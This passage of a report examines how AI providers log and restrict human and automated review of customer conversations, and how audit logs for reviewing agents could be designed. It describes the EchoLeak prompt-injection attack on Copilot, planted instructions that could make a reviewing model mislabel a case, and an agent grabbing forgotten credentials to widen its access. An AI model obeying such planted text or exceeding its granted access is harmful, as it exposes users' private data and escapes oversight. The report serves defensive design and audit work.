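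Anthropic makes the exception because the customer's data has changed status, regardless of who changed it. This principle is sensible and could extend further than Anthropic takes it. If an automated reviewer puts a customer's account on a list for possible suspension, the customer's position has also changed, but no event records it.

### Microsoft's AI reviewers

Microsoft has gone further than Anthropic in describing AI that replaces human reviewers. *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2023) reported that Microsoft employees reviewed flagged prompts from Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. On November 18, 2024, Microsoft added AI review to its description of how it handles this data. AI models now review flagged prompts by default, and people step in when necessary.

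Classifiers first look for harmful content in prompts and responses and rate its severity. Other software then looks for patterns in a customer's use. According to Microsoft, it considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer's behavior suggests intent, such as repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material to confirm the earlier result and help decide what to do. If Microsoft concludes that the abuse has passed a threshold, it emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

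Employees may review a case when the AI model isn't confident enough in a complex context, or when the automated system is unavailable. They work under several controls:

- They can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.
- They retrieve it by the number of the individual request, so they can't browse a customer's data.
- They use secure workstations, which are locked-down computers reserved for sensitive work.
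- A team manager has to approve access when the need arises, under a procedure called just-in-time approval that normally grants access for a limited time.

For models running in the European Economic Area, the reviewers must also be located there.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't apply the request numbers, the workstations or the manager's approval to the AI reviewer. Microsoft promises instead that the model processes prompts only to check the flag and inform the decision, and that the monitoring system doesn't store them for this review or use them to train models.

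Some of the difference between the controls on human and AI reviewers is reasonable. A model doesn't use a workstation, so requiring a secure one would be meaningless, and requiring a manager to approve each automated review would remove most of its speed. But the request number could apply to AI reviewers too, because it limits how much a reviewer can open, and a program can obey that limit at least as easily as a person can. The AI reviewer may well receive only the sampled prompts, which would have the same effect, and Microsoft could confirm whether it does.

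Not storing the prompts protects privacy but makes the review harder to check. If the AI model wrongly confirms a flag and nobody has kept the text, an auditor can't run the review again. Microsoft stores prompts separately for human review, but customers with highly confidential data, plausibly including the hospital, can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which switches off both the storage and the human review.

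Automated review can continue under that arrangement, and Microsoft may restrict the customer's access if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse. Microsoft warns in its monitoring documentation that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. The hospital would therefore still have the AI reviewer, but no Microsoft employees to handle the uncertain cases it produces. The AI reviewer might mistake a series of charts about injured children for abusive content, and nobody at Microsoft would read them before the hospital got an email. Microsoft may also ask such a customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of suspension.

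The hospital can confirm that storage is off by checking for a setting called ContentLogging with the value "false", which appears only when storage is off. This doesn't show what the AI model read before or after the setting changed. Neither of Microsoft's two documents mentions a log where customers could see individual reviews, by people or by AI.

### Google Cloud and its AI support agent

Google's log is also called Access Transparency, and it reaches far more customers than Anthropic's because Google turns it on by default for every organization on Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, each entry contains the resource someone opened, the action, the time, the reason, and the accessor's job family, employer and country. Like Anthropic, Google doesn't name the employee. It gives all accesses with the same justification a common event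 number, so a customer can tell whether multiple entries belong to the same investigation.

Google's access logs use five reason codes, including one for legal requests. If a customer has asked for support, the entry also gives the case number. For internal investigations, Google doesn't share its ticket number, and it uses a single code for security, fraud, abuse and compliance reviews. A customer therefore learns roughly as little about abuse reviews from Google as from Anthropic. "DATA_READ" in an entry means that the employee had permission to read customer data, not that they did.

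Customers can add a feature called Access Approval to approve or refuse many kinds of access in advance. A hospital could, for instance, allow only access that follows from its own support requests, but Google can automatically approve and log emergency access.

Most of Google's automated systems leave no entry in the access logs. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* justifies this on the grounds that a job qualifies as a standard automated system only if its code has a verified owner and has gone through a security and privacy review involving several parties. This is a good justification for a backup program, because the reviewers can read the code and work out which files it will copy. But what an AI agent opens next depends on the model and on the text it has just read, which may include instructions planted by a user, so reviewers can't tell from the agent's code which records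 it will open.

Google seems to accept part of this argument. In its log, the job title "Support Agent" means that the actor was an AI support agent, and the entry shows question marks in place of the office country and physical location. This is the only example in the four companies' documentation of a customer log that lists an AI as the reader. Customers could easily miss it, because "Support Agent" sounds like a person's job and Google also uses question marks when an employee's location is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency release notes* record the addition of job titles in November 2022 and event numbers in September 2023, but have no entry for AI support agents through July 2026.

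It is uncertain whether the same treatment extends to AI that investigates abuse. Google's abuse-monitoring policy, set out in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, varies by model. For many of its own models, Google may store a customer's prompts if classifiers detect something suspicious, and employees may then read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt by default. For other companies' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI," such as Claude Mythos and GPT Astra, Google stores all prompts and responses. Google and the model's supplier then use "automated investigative tools" on them.

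Google says that Access Transparency applies to these stored conversations, so an employee who opens one should leave a log entry. The investigative tools probably count as standard automated systems and leave none, though Google doesn't say so. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Google Cloud face a further gap, because they have to share their stored prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google's log records access by Google's personnel, and Anthropic's log doesn't cover Claude on Google Cloud. If an Anthropic employee read one of those prompts, it is unclear which log, if any, would show the customer that access.

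### OpenAI's logs

OpenAI also keeps what it calls abuse monitoring logs, which serve a different purpose from access logs. They record what the customer did, for reviewers to read. OpenAI says they can contain the customer's prompts and responses, along with classifier results.

OpenAI offers other logs to business customers. Its *Compliance API documentation* lists audit, authentication and app logs among those a workspace owner or administrator can make available, and OpenAI has also announced logs for Codex, its programming agent. These logs help an employer see what its own staff did, but OpenAI doesn't appear to offer customers a log of when OpenAI employees viewed their content.

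OpenAI staff do view some customer content. Certain customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and responses after processing them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw this for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI notifies the affected customer in writing before making this change, but that notice is much less informative than a log entry each time someone reads a message.

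OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* allows customers to request audits and inspections where data protection law requires them, under a confidentiality agreement and at the customer's sole expense. That might suit a bank with general doubts about OpenAI's controls, but few customers would pay for an audit to find out who had read a single conversation.

| Provider | Who reads for signs of abuse | What the log records | Who can see the log | What is excluded |
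|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated safety systems; employees under a published reason code | Each human view, with time, message, department and reason; preservation of content | Eligible business customers who ask for it | Machine reading, except when it leads to preservation; employees' names; consumer plans and several business products |
| Microsoft (Azure) | AI models by default; employees when the AI is unsure or unavailable | No log of individual reviews described | No customer access described | Human review and its data storage, for customers with modified monitoring |
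| Google Cloud | Classifiers and investigative tools; authorized employees | Staff access, with time, resource, reason, job family and country; access by AI support agents | Google Cloud organizations, by default | Standard automated systems; employees' names; access that Google may not legally disclose |
| OpenAI (API) | Automated systems; employees in some cases | Customers' content and classifier results | Apparently no customer log of staff views | Customer content, for most purposes, under zero data retention |

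All of these arrangements are for organizations. Even under the most generous of them, the knee patient would learn that a provider's employee had read about her only if the hospital matched the event to her record and chose to tell her.

### The case for leaving machines out

A model has to process a prompt to answer it, so in one sense a machine reads everything a customer sends. Logging each of these reads would duplicate the customer's own record of its requests. Safety classifiers also run routinely, and logging every scan would make the few human views hard to find, as it would in a log shown to users. It would also make an alert for each new event useless.

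But the volume is mostly a reason to separate the two kinds of event. Anthropic already gives preservation its own event type so that customers can filter for it, and it could do the same for machine reviews.

Secrecy is a better reason to leave automated reviews out of the log. If each review produced an event, a customer testing ways to misuse a model could learn which prompts drew closer scrutiny and adjust the wording until the events stopped. Records of human views reveal similar information, though, and Anthropic discloses those to eligible customers after a delay. A longer delay for machine reviews might solve much of the problem, but it would make the log less useful to honest customers.

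### The case against

Excluding automated review from access logs made more sense when software only chose what people would read. At Microsoft, an AI model's review can now contribute to a suspension without any employee seeing the prompts. OpenAI is testing a system in which staff never see the customer's content, even after it has been flagged. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that staff instead receive a signal giving the type of activity, which they can use to decide on enforcement. In both cases, a log of human views would be empty even if the review led to the customer losing its account. An automated reviewer could also recommend a referral to the police, and a person might approve it after reading only the summary.

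Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. If a person had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken about 165 people working eight hours every day. A company of Anthropic's size could do that, but it seems more likely that software made or largely determined many of the decisions to ban accounts. Some bans, such as those for using Claude from an unsupported country, may have required no reading.

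A provider could answer most objections to logging by separating routine classification from the investigation of a particular user. A classifier applies the same test to every message from every user, while an investigating agent starts with one account and decides what to open next. Suppose a classifier flags a message, and an agent then searches six months of the account's history, opens 40 messages and recommends a ban. An eligible customer would receive 40 log events if an Anthropic employee opened those messages, but none if an agent opened them inside the automated pipeline and no person looked.

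Microsoft's AI reviewer falls between the two. It judges particular prompts that have already been flagged and doesn't appear to search a customer's history on its own. But its judgments can count against the customer, which is enough reason to log them. The volume would be manageable because the reviewer sees only a sample of flagged material. If the hospital sent a million requests a day, software flagged one in 10,000 and the AI reviewed every flag, there would be 100 events to log each day.

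Judging by Google's support agent, such entries seem practical, at least for an agent that works on identifiable cases. Anthropic's event format already has a field for the type of actor, though its only possible value for now is a member of Anthropic's staff.

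## Limiting what an automated reviewer can see and do

An automated reviewer's permissions and tools determine which user data it can open, and an access log records only the data it did open. Because agents read so fast, a company that wants one to see only the data it needs has to build that limit into the systems around the model. An instruction to read only what the case requires is worth including, but it won't stop a model that misjudges what it needs.

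Suppose the chatbot company uses an agent to triage messages that a classifier flags for violence. The screenwriter types, "He waits by the side door until the lunch bell, then goes in," and the classifier flags the message. The company has to decide what the agent may open next and what it may do with what it reads.

### An identity and a permission for each case

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. The quickest way to connect an agent to stored conversations is to lend it an employee's login or an account that several programs share, but the post warns that sharing credentials makes it hard to hold anyone accountable.

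Giving the agent a separate identity does not reduce its accuracy. It prevents confusion about who did what, but it does not limit which conversations the agent can read. Each version of the agent should also have its own identity.

An agent's permissions determine what it can see and do. NIST points out that anyone who has a long-lived key can use it, and that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The company could instead issue a credential when the flag opens the screenwriter's case, make it work only for that case and let it expire when the case closes. A thief would then get part of one conversation at most, and the agent couldn't return to her pages later for another purpose. The main drawback is that the company would have to open a new case to review late evidence, such as a report from another user.

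This control fails if opening a case is too easy. An employee who wants to read his former partner's chats could report one himself and let the agent summarize it. An employee should therefore need a colleague's approval to open a case. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find credentials somebody forgot to delete and use them to get more access.

When an employee gives the agent a task, the agent should be able to open only the data that both it and the employee are allowed to open. Otherwise, a billing clerk could use the agent to read conversations she isn't allowed to see. Authority is harder to track when one agent passes part of a task to another. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to ensure authority shrinks with each handover.

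Much about how to limit an agent's access is unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence," its term for AI), offers a summary of the comments and invites more. NCCoE plans a practice guide but has not published one.

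### Record numbers instead of a search box

An agent that can search all stored conversations can look up anyone. Letting it open conversations only by record number prevents speculative searches by the agent and by anyone who instructs it, because someone or something must give it the number. Microsoft's human reviewers work in a similar way, retrieving flagged prompts by request number. However, this restriction also prevents the agent from finding relevant conversations that nobody has connected to the case.

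The control fails if the agent decides for itself which numbers it gets, so a separate program should decide, using fixed rules. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a document-retrieval system designed this way, in which the language model takes no part in the access decision. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so a company can test them in advance. But a program can check only that the agent gave a reason from an approved list, not whether the reason is good, so a person has to judge the most intrusive requests.

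### From one message to linked accounts

A reasonable set of rules for the violence agent might look like this:

| What the agent may read | What should justify it | Who or what grants it |
|---|---|---|
| The flagged message | A classifier's flag or a user's report | Software, automatically |
| The ten messages around it | The message alone doesn't settle the case | Software, which records the label "unclear" |
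| The whole conversation | A specific question that the ten messages leave open | Software, with staff checking a sample of requests |
| The account's history | Signs of a real target or plan, plus search terms and a date range | An employee outside the team that runs the agent |
| Linked accounts | A serious risk in the first account and evidence that the same person uses the others | Two employees, one of them from the privacy team |

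The screenwriter's case closes at the second step because one of the surrounding messages reads, "Cut the narrator from scene 12," so the agent never sees her chats about her divorce.

Another user might send nearly the same sentence, but not as part of a script. Earlier in the conversation, he has asked about a named school's timetable and mentioned his brother's gun. An employee then lets the agent search the last 90 days of his account for the school's name and for weapons. The agent receives only the matching messages, not all three years of his chats.

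Linked accounts need the strictest rule because the link may be wrong. Two sisters who share a laptop and a payment card can look like one person, and the agent would then read the chats of someone nobody had flagged. But the company needs some way to review linked accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account shows.

NIST warns against relying too heavily on a person to approve every step, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. In the earlier illustration of 90,000 flagged conversations a week, if one in 50 led to a request for the account's history, employees would have 1,800 requests to judge. At five minutes each, that is 150 hours, or about four people's work. If employees also had to approve access to the ten surrounding messages in each case, they would have tens of thousands more requests and would approve most of them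 with little thought.

Starting with so little text will cause some mistakes, since a coded threat can look harmless in ten messages. The company can measure how often this happens by having a reviewer read the whole conversation in a random sample of cases that closed at the second step. Ten messages are probably enough if the verdict changes in one case out of 500, but too few if it changes in one out of ten.

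### Misuse that appears only across many sessions

Some misuse can't be seen in any single conversation. A stalker might ask on Monday for help with a friendly message, on Thursday when a certain gym closes, and a week later which street a photograph shows. A reviewer limited to one case at a time would dismiss all three. But if the agent read every user's history to find him, need-to-know limits would no longer protect anyone. A combined history can also reveal much more than its parts. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the person asking may see the result.

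One compromise is to look for patterns in the labels without reading the text. Suppose each of the stalker's conversations got the label "locating a person, low risk." A simple program could count such labels and open a new case after the third in a month, with permission to read all three conversations together. This sacrifices little privacy, but it fails if the classifiers never labeled the conversations.

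Another approach is to summarize large groups of conversations. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, removes personal details from chats, groups similar chats together and writes a short summary of each group. Companies can use such systems to notice new kinds of misuse without opening individual chats.

The summaries can still reveal individuals' secrets. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the synthetic chats they targeted. Clio's redaction, grouping and final check by another model did not prevent this. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further safeguards. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit didn't consider the kind of attacker they describe.

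Summaries of user conversations are much more likely to leak sensitive data when they quote examples. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted secret strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations and summarized the conversations in groups. When the summaries quoted examples, they revealed planted strings in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Simple safeguards eliminated the measured leaks.

### Redaction before reading

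A company can also remove names, addresses and similar details before the agent reads a conversation, so that the agent can't repeat them in a summary or be influenced by them. How well this works depends on the text, as shown in OpenAI's (2026) model card for Privacy Filter, a free redaction model small enough to run on a laptop. On a large synthetic benchmark, the model found 98 percent of the personal information, and 94 percent of what it marked was correct.

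On synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, Privacy Filter found only 79.5 percent of personal details, and just 41 percent of what it marked was correct. The second figure is partly unfair because the dataset counts only the questioner's own details as personal, so masking someone else's name counts as an error. Training the model on a tenth of the dataset raised both figures to about 96 percent. A company should therefore test and tune a redaction tool on its own kind of conversations. Privacy Filter also relies on context. It found 92 percent of phone numbers when the text introduced them as such, but only 32 percent when they stood alone.

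Redaction doesn't necessarily make a reviewer less accurate. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to predict from case documents whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Their best model scored 0.86 out of 1 on the original texts. It did just as well when placeholders such as "[PERSON]" replaced the names, and scored 0.84 when rows of X's replaced them.

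In a violence case, a name may be the most important evidence, although court outcomes rarely depend on one. "I'll be at [ORGANIZATION] on Friday" could refer to a real school or an invented one. OpenAI warns that too much redaction can remove context that reviewers need. The company could use numbered placeholders, such as "School 1," and have a separate program check whether School 1 exists near the user and return only a yes or no to the agent.

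Redaction fails most often when the remaining details identify the person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve redaction tools on synthetic texts based on US census data. After redaction, the risk of identifying the person was 44 percent when the original text gave the details in a standard form and 69 percent when it gave them in unusual ways. Tools based on language models generally performed better.

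In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote interview transcripts from public information about real people and tested whether AI agents could identify the people. They then masked the names in a sample of the transcripts that agents could identify, and at least one agent still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the sample. All of these people had linked their names to their work online, so an ordinary user would probably be harder to identify. But a chatbot user may reveal much more in a year of conversations than a transcript with eight answers does.

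### Few tools and no memory

Web search makes it easier for agents to identify people, and taking away the search tool is more reliable than forbidding its use. In Wen and Li's tests, three models without search identified 15 to 28 percent of the people, while the best agents with search identified about 48 percent. Telling agents to protect privacy made them name people much less often, but in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes identify people during harmless tasks without being asked to.

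The violence agent needs to read the pages in its case, request more pages and return a result. It doesn't need email, a web browser or the ability to run code. Without a browser, it can't check whether a disturbing passage comes from a published novel, so it will pass some innocent cases to a person. Tool limits tend to weaken over time, as someone adds a convenient tool without reconsidering what it makes possible in combination with the others.

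The agent should also start each case with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise it might mention one user's illness in another user's summary. *InferPriv* (2026) tests assistants for a subtler problem, in which a reader can infer something from an assistant's stored memories by reading routine messages that never state it. Two models from different companies leaked in similar patterns, so using one to check the other may not help much.

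Without memory, the agent can't learn from its mistakes. If appeals show that it keeps misreading rap lyrics, the company has to change the agent's written instructions. This is slower, but an auditor can see what changed and when. The control fails if information is kept elsewhere, such as in a shared notes folder or in the data used to train the next version.

### Labels, and summaries with limits of their own

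The safest output is a choice from a fixed list, such as "violence, fictional, close," because it leaves little room for private details. Some systems send staff only a signal of this kind. Even output with no visible secrets can carry traces of them. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave models a secret PIN and asked them for lists of random numbers. An observer with a copy of the model could often work out the PIN from the lists, but did no better than chance when the task left the model almost no choice about what to write.

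A label doesn't explain why the reviewer chose it. An employee deciding whether to call the police needs those reasons, and so does a user who appeals. Nor can anyone tell from the label alone whether it is correct. Many companies will therefore want a short summary for serious cases.

A summary can disclose things that have nothing to do with the flag. *Capable but Careless* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn a to-do list into a quick update and included a reminder to ask a dermatologist about a follow-up biopsy. People also leak private information, but Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, found that doctors who wrote private summaries of health records leaked significantly less than the models did.

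The length of a model's answers seems to affect privacy more than one might expect. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had models answer medical questions using patients' notes that contained invented sensitive facts. One small model, instructed to protect privacy, revealed at least one such fact in 54.6 percent of its answers. Limiting answers to 100 words reduced this to 14.8 percent, while their usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. Giving the model a third as much of the notes lowered usefulness further, to 4.30, and reduced leaks only moderately.

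The questions were designed to make the sensitive facts useful, so the leak rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. Instructions alone were unreliable, as they cut the share of answers that leaked from 89 to 61 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 but made no difference for Qwen 3.6. For US hospitals, a word limit may be one of the easiest ways to apply the minimum necessary rule to an agent's output.

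A summary can also distort what a user wrote. Suppose the screenwriter had typed, "My producer wants the ending by Friday. I could kill him." An agent might summarize this as "User expresses intent to kill a man, with a deadline of Friday." Each part has some basis in the text, but the summary is badly wrong. Quoting her exact words would prevent the mistake but, as Mehta's results suggest, it would also spread private text. A better rule is for the agent to cite a message number for every claim, so that an employee with permission can check the original.

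Finally, records derived from a conversation, such as scores and summaries, can outlive it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged consumer chats that violate its rules for up to two years, but their safety classification scores for up to seven. A score can therefore count against a user for five years after the text that might have disproved it is gone. Detecting patterns of misuse is a fair reason to keep a bare score that long, but a weak reason to keep a written summary of personal details, such as those of someone's marriage. A summary should normally be deleted with the conversation, and until then only people who may open the conversation should be able to read it.

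### When the text gives instructions

Companies can train models to ignore prompt injection, in which a flagged conversation contains instructions to its reviewer, but they can't count on that training to work. Booth and colleagues ask what prevents these attacks and what limits the damage when one succeeds. Separating reading from acting is a good way to limit the damage.

In this design, the model that reads the conversation can only return a label. A separate program, which does not receive the text, acts on the label by closing the case or passing it to a person. An instruction hidden in the conversation can still produce a wrong label, but it can't make the model open another user's chats or send anything out of the company.

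A dangerous user may only want a wrong label, though. If he persuades the model to answer "fictional, close," the separation still protects everybody else's data but doesn't protect his intended victim, so the company still needs people to check a sample of dismissed cases. Free-text summaries also weaken the separation, because they can pass a planted instruction to the next model that reads them.

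EchoLeak, a flaw that the security firm Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what can happen without this separation. Copilot can search an organization's emails and documents. An outsider could send an email that caused Copilot to gather internal data and send it out, without the recipient clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes this as the first real-world attack of its kind on a language-model product in use.

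According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot required an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organization's content, its tendency to follow instructions in text it retrieved, and a way to send a request outside the organization. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers.

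Removing any one of those four elements would have stopped the attack. An automated reviewer has to read text from strangers and may follow instructions in it, but a company can control what data the reviewer can access and how it can send data out. If an agent can open only one case and return only one of a dozen labels, an attacker can reach very little data and has almost no way to extract it.

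### The emails Copilot was supposed to skip

A second Copilot incident involved no attacker. In January 2026, Microsoft identified a bug that let Copilot Chat summarize emails labeled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes, though threads in those folders may have included incoming emails. The labels and the organizations' data loss prevention rules, which block the use of sensitive material, should have prevented Copilot from using these emails. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the failure to a code error, so the model's own behavior wasn't the cause. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) notes that Microsoft deployed a fix.

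Because these were users' own folders, most of the summaries probably went to people who could already open the emails. That limits the harm, but the organizations had decided that an AI system shouldn't process these messages, and for a time their decision had no effect. An affected organization would want to know which emails Copilot had summarized, but Copilot's audit log has had gaps.

Labeling an email confidential protects it only if some program enforces the label. The safest place to do that is the system that stores the emails, which can block any AI tool from retrieving confidential messages. If the check is inside the assistant, one coding error can disable it for every customer. Organizations can also test the control themselves by putting a harmless email with a confidential label and an unusual phrase in each folder, then regularly asking the assistant about the phrase. If the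 assistant finds the email, the control has failed.

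## What a log of automated review should contain

Two months after the agent closed the screenwriter's case, an auditor picks it for a check. The agent had permission to read only the flagged message and the ten around it. The agent keeps no memory of its cases and no colleague was watching, so the auditor has to rely on what the company recorded at the time to check whether the agent stayed within that limit.

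A log of automated review should show what the agent read, on whose authority, why, and what happened as a result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list for AI agents in general and adds whether anyone could have changed the evidence since it was recorded.

### From questions to fields

The log has to list individual messages to show what the agent read. Nian and colleagues distinguish between logging that an action happened and logging enough to reconstruct it. In their example, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the search terms and results. An entry such as "Violence agent opened case 5531" would also leave out too much, because the agent could have read eleven messages or three years of chats.

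The log should record, in separate fields, the permission the agent used and the person behind the review. That person is the employee who requested the review or, if a classifier started it automatically, the manager responsible for the agent. When agents hand tasks to other agents, a log may show only the last agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes recording the whole chain, starting with the person on whose behalf the first agent acted.

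The log should record why each review took place, including the flag that started the case and the instructions the agent was following that day. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a health system whose AI tool drafts visit notes. Months after the tool is introduced, staff notice that follow-ups on abnormal test results have been late. To find out whether the tool contributed, investigators need to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit, and who approved the tool's use beyond a small group of early users. These details are often in vendor documents, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and waivers recorded in the same log as technical events, so each entry for an automated reviewer should point to a record of who approved the reviewer's instructions.

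To answer the last question, the log should record the reviewer's output, everyone who received it (since summaries get forwarded), the decision, and the dates when the company will delete the text and the record.

The log should also include failed requests. Suppose the agent asks for the account's history, fails to get it, and succeeds a minute later by giving a different reason. An auditor who saw only the second request would see nothing wrong.

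A single missing field can prevent an auditor from checking whether an agent followed a rule. Under the rules sketched earlier for the violence agent, an employee outside the agent's team has to approve any search of an account's history. If the log doesn't have a field for the approver, the auditor can't tell whether the agent obeyed that rule, however many entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove this for machine-checkable rules in general, though they admit it isn't a deep result. A company should therefore write its access rules first, then check that the log has every field the rules mention.

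### An invented record

Both entries in this table are invented. One shows what an access log might record if a human reviewed the screenwriter's case, and the other shows what a fuller log might record if an agent did.

| Field | Human reviewer | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:06 | November 12, 2026, 14:06:03 to 14:06:09 |
| Reader | Staff 2217 | Violence triage agent, version 4.2 |
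| Model | Not applicable | Model M, release of September 30, 2026 |
| Instructions | Not recorded | Set 31, approval record A-118 |
| Case and trigger | Case 5531, violence flag | Case 5531, violence classifier 12, score 0.81 (threshold 0.75), message 214 |
| Authority | Not recorded | Automatic review, no individual request |
| Opened | Conversation 88140 | Conversation 88140: message 214, then 209–213 and 215–219, reason "unclear" |
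| Refused requests | Not recorded | None |
| Tools called | Not recorded | Message reader, twice |
| Fingerprint of text read | Not recorded | 9b04…e17c |
| Output | Not recorded | "Violence, fictional, close," citing message 216 |
| Recipient | Not recorded | Case-closing program, no person |
| Decision | Not recorded | Closed without human review |
| Accountable person | Staff 2217 | Staff 0418, manager of violence review |
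| Deletion | Not recorded | Messages: May 12, 2027. This record: November 12, 2031 |
| Entry written by | Review tool | Conversation store |

A log entry for a human reviewer can be short because the company can ask her for details, at least for a few weeks. An auditor learns very little from an entry like "agent X opened file Y" when one agent opens every flagged conversation. The fields that differ between cases are more useful, such as the agent's version, what triggered the review, which messages the agent read and the result.

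Keeping the longer record doesn't need to take up anyone's time, because software already holds nearly all of these values when the case runs. The agent supplies only the label and the message it cites.

### Draft formats

No finished standard sets out these fields. In June 2026, Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage.

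*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a detailed log format for agents. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the action, the outcome, and whether the entry was made before or after the action. The last field is useful because an entry made before the action shows that some check took place in time to stop it, whereas a later entry shows only what happened.

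The format fits automated review less well in other respects. The field for the model is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the employee who gave the agent its task. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a log entry before any action that changes something outside the agent. Opening a conversation changes nothing, so it wouldn't require one. The draft also stores the details of each tool call only as a hash, a kind of fingerprint that hides the original. This protects users' text but would also hide the conversation's ID number, which is the first thing an auditor would look for. A company using the format should record that number separately.

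### Stated reasons and reruns

The invented record has no field for the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log this reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. But the reason an agent states may not be the real one. The agent might write that it closed the case because message 216 mentions a scene number, when it was actually responding to the polished prose. If so, it would also close a case involving a well-written threat.

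The explanation is still useful as a lead. The auditor can check whether the agent opened message 216 and whether the message mentions a scene. If either is false, the explanation is wrong. If both are true, she can remove the message and run the agent again. If it still closes the case, the scene number wasn't essential. A company that logs explanations should label them as the agent's stated reasons, so that nobody mistakes them for findings.

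Rerunning a case can produce a different label even if the original record is accurate, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Switching off the randomness helps, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change a close decision, and the provider may have retired the model by the time of the rerun. Several reruns are better than one. If 19 out of 20 close the case, the original decision was typical of the agent, but if only 11 do, the decision was close to chance and a person should have read the messages.

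Logging everything needed to rerun every case, including the exact text and tool outputs, would create an extra archive of the company's most sensitive conversations. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a full record of an agent's work, in which each session record combines prompts, responses and the content of tool calls with the user's verified email address. That much detail may be reasonable for an employer checking how its staff use an agent, but it would be hard to justify for everyone whose message set off a classifier.

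It is cheaper to leave the text in the conversation store, under its normal deletion date, and log only a fingerprint of it. Until the text is deleted, the auditor can confirm that it is what the agent read and run the case again, but afterward she has only the log entry. For reviews that led to a ban or a referral, the company could keep the text until the appeal period ends.

### Making changes detectable

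The auditor also needs to know that nobody edited the record after a complaint. In an ordinary database, an administrator can often change an entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such changes detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. If someone changes one comma in an entry, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

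The simplest design is a chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. But to check an old entry against the newest hash, the auditor has to work through every entry in between. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains a faster design called a Merkle tree. For a log with eight entries, it works like this:

1. The company hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
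2. It joins neighboring hashes and hashes each pair, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. The others are h34, h56 and h78.
3. It does the same with those four, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes these two together. The result, called the root, depends on every character of all eight entries.
5. It signs the root and the number of entries with its private key, so it can't easily deny them later.

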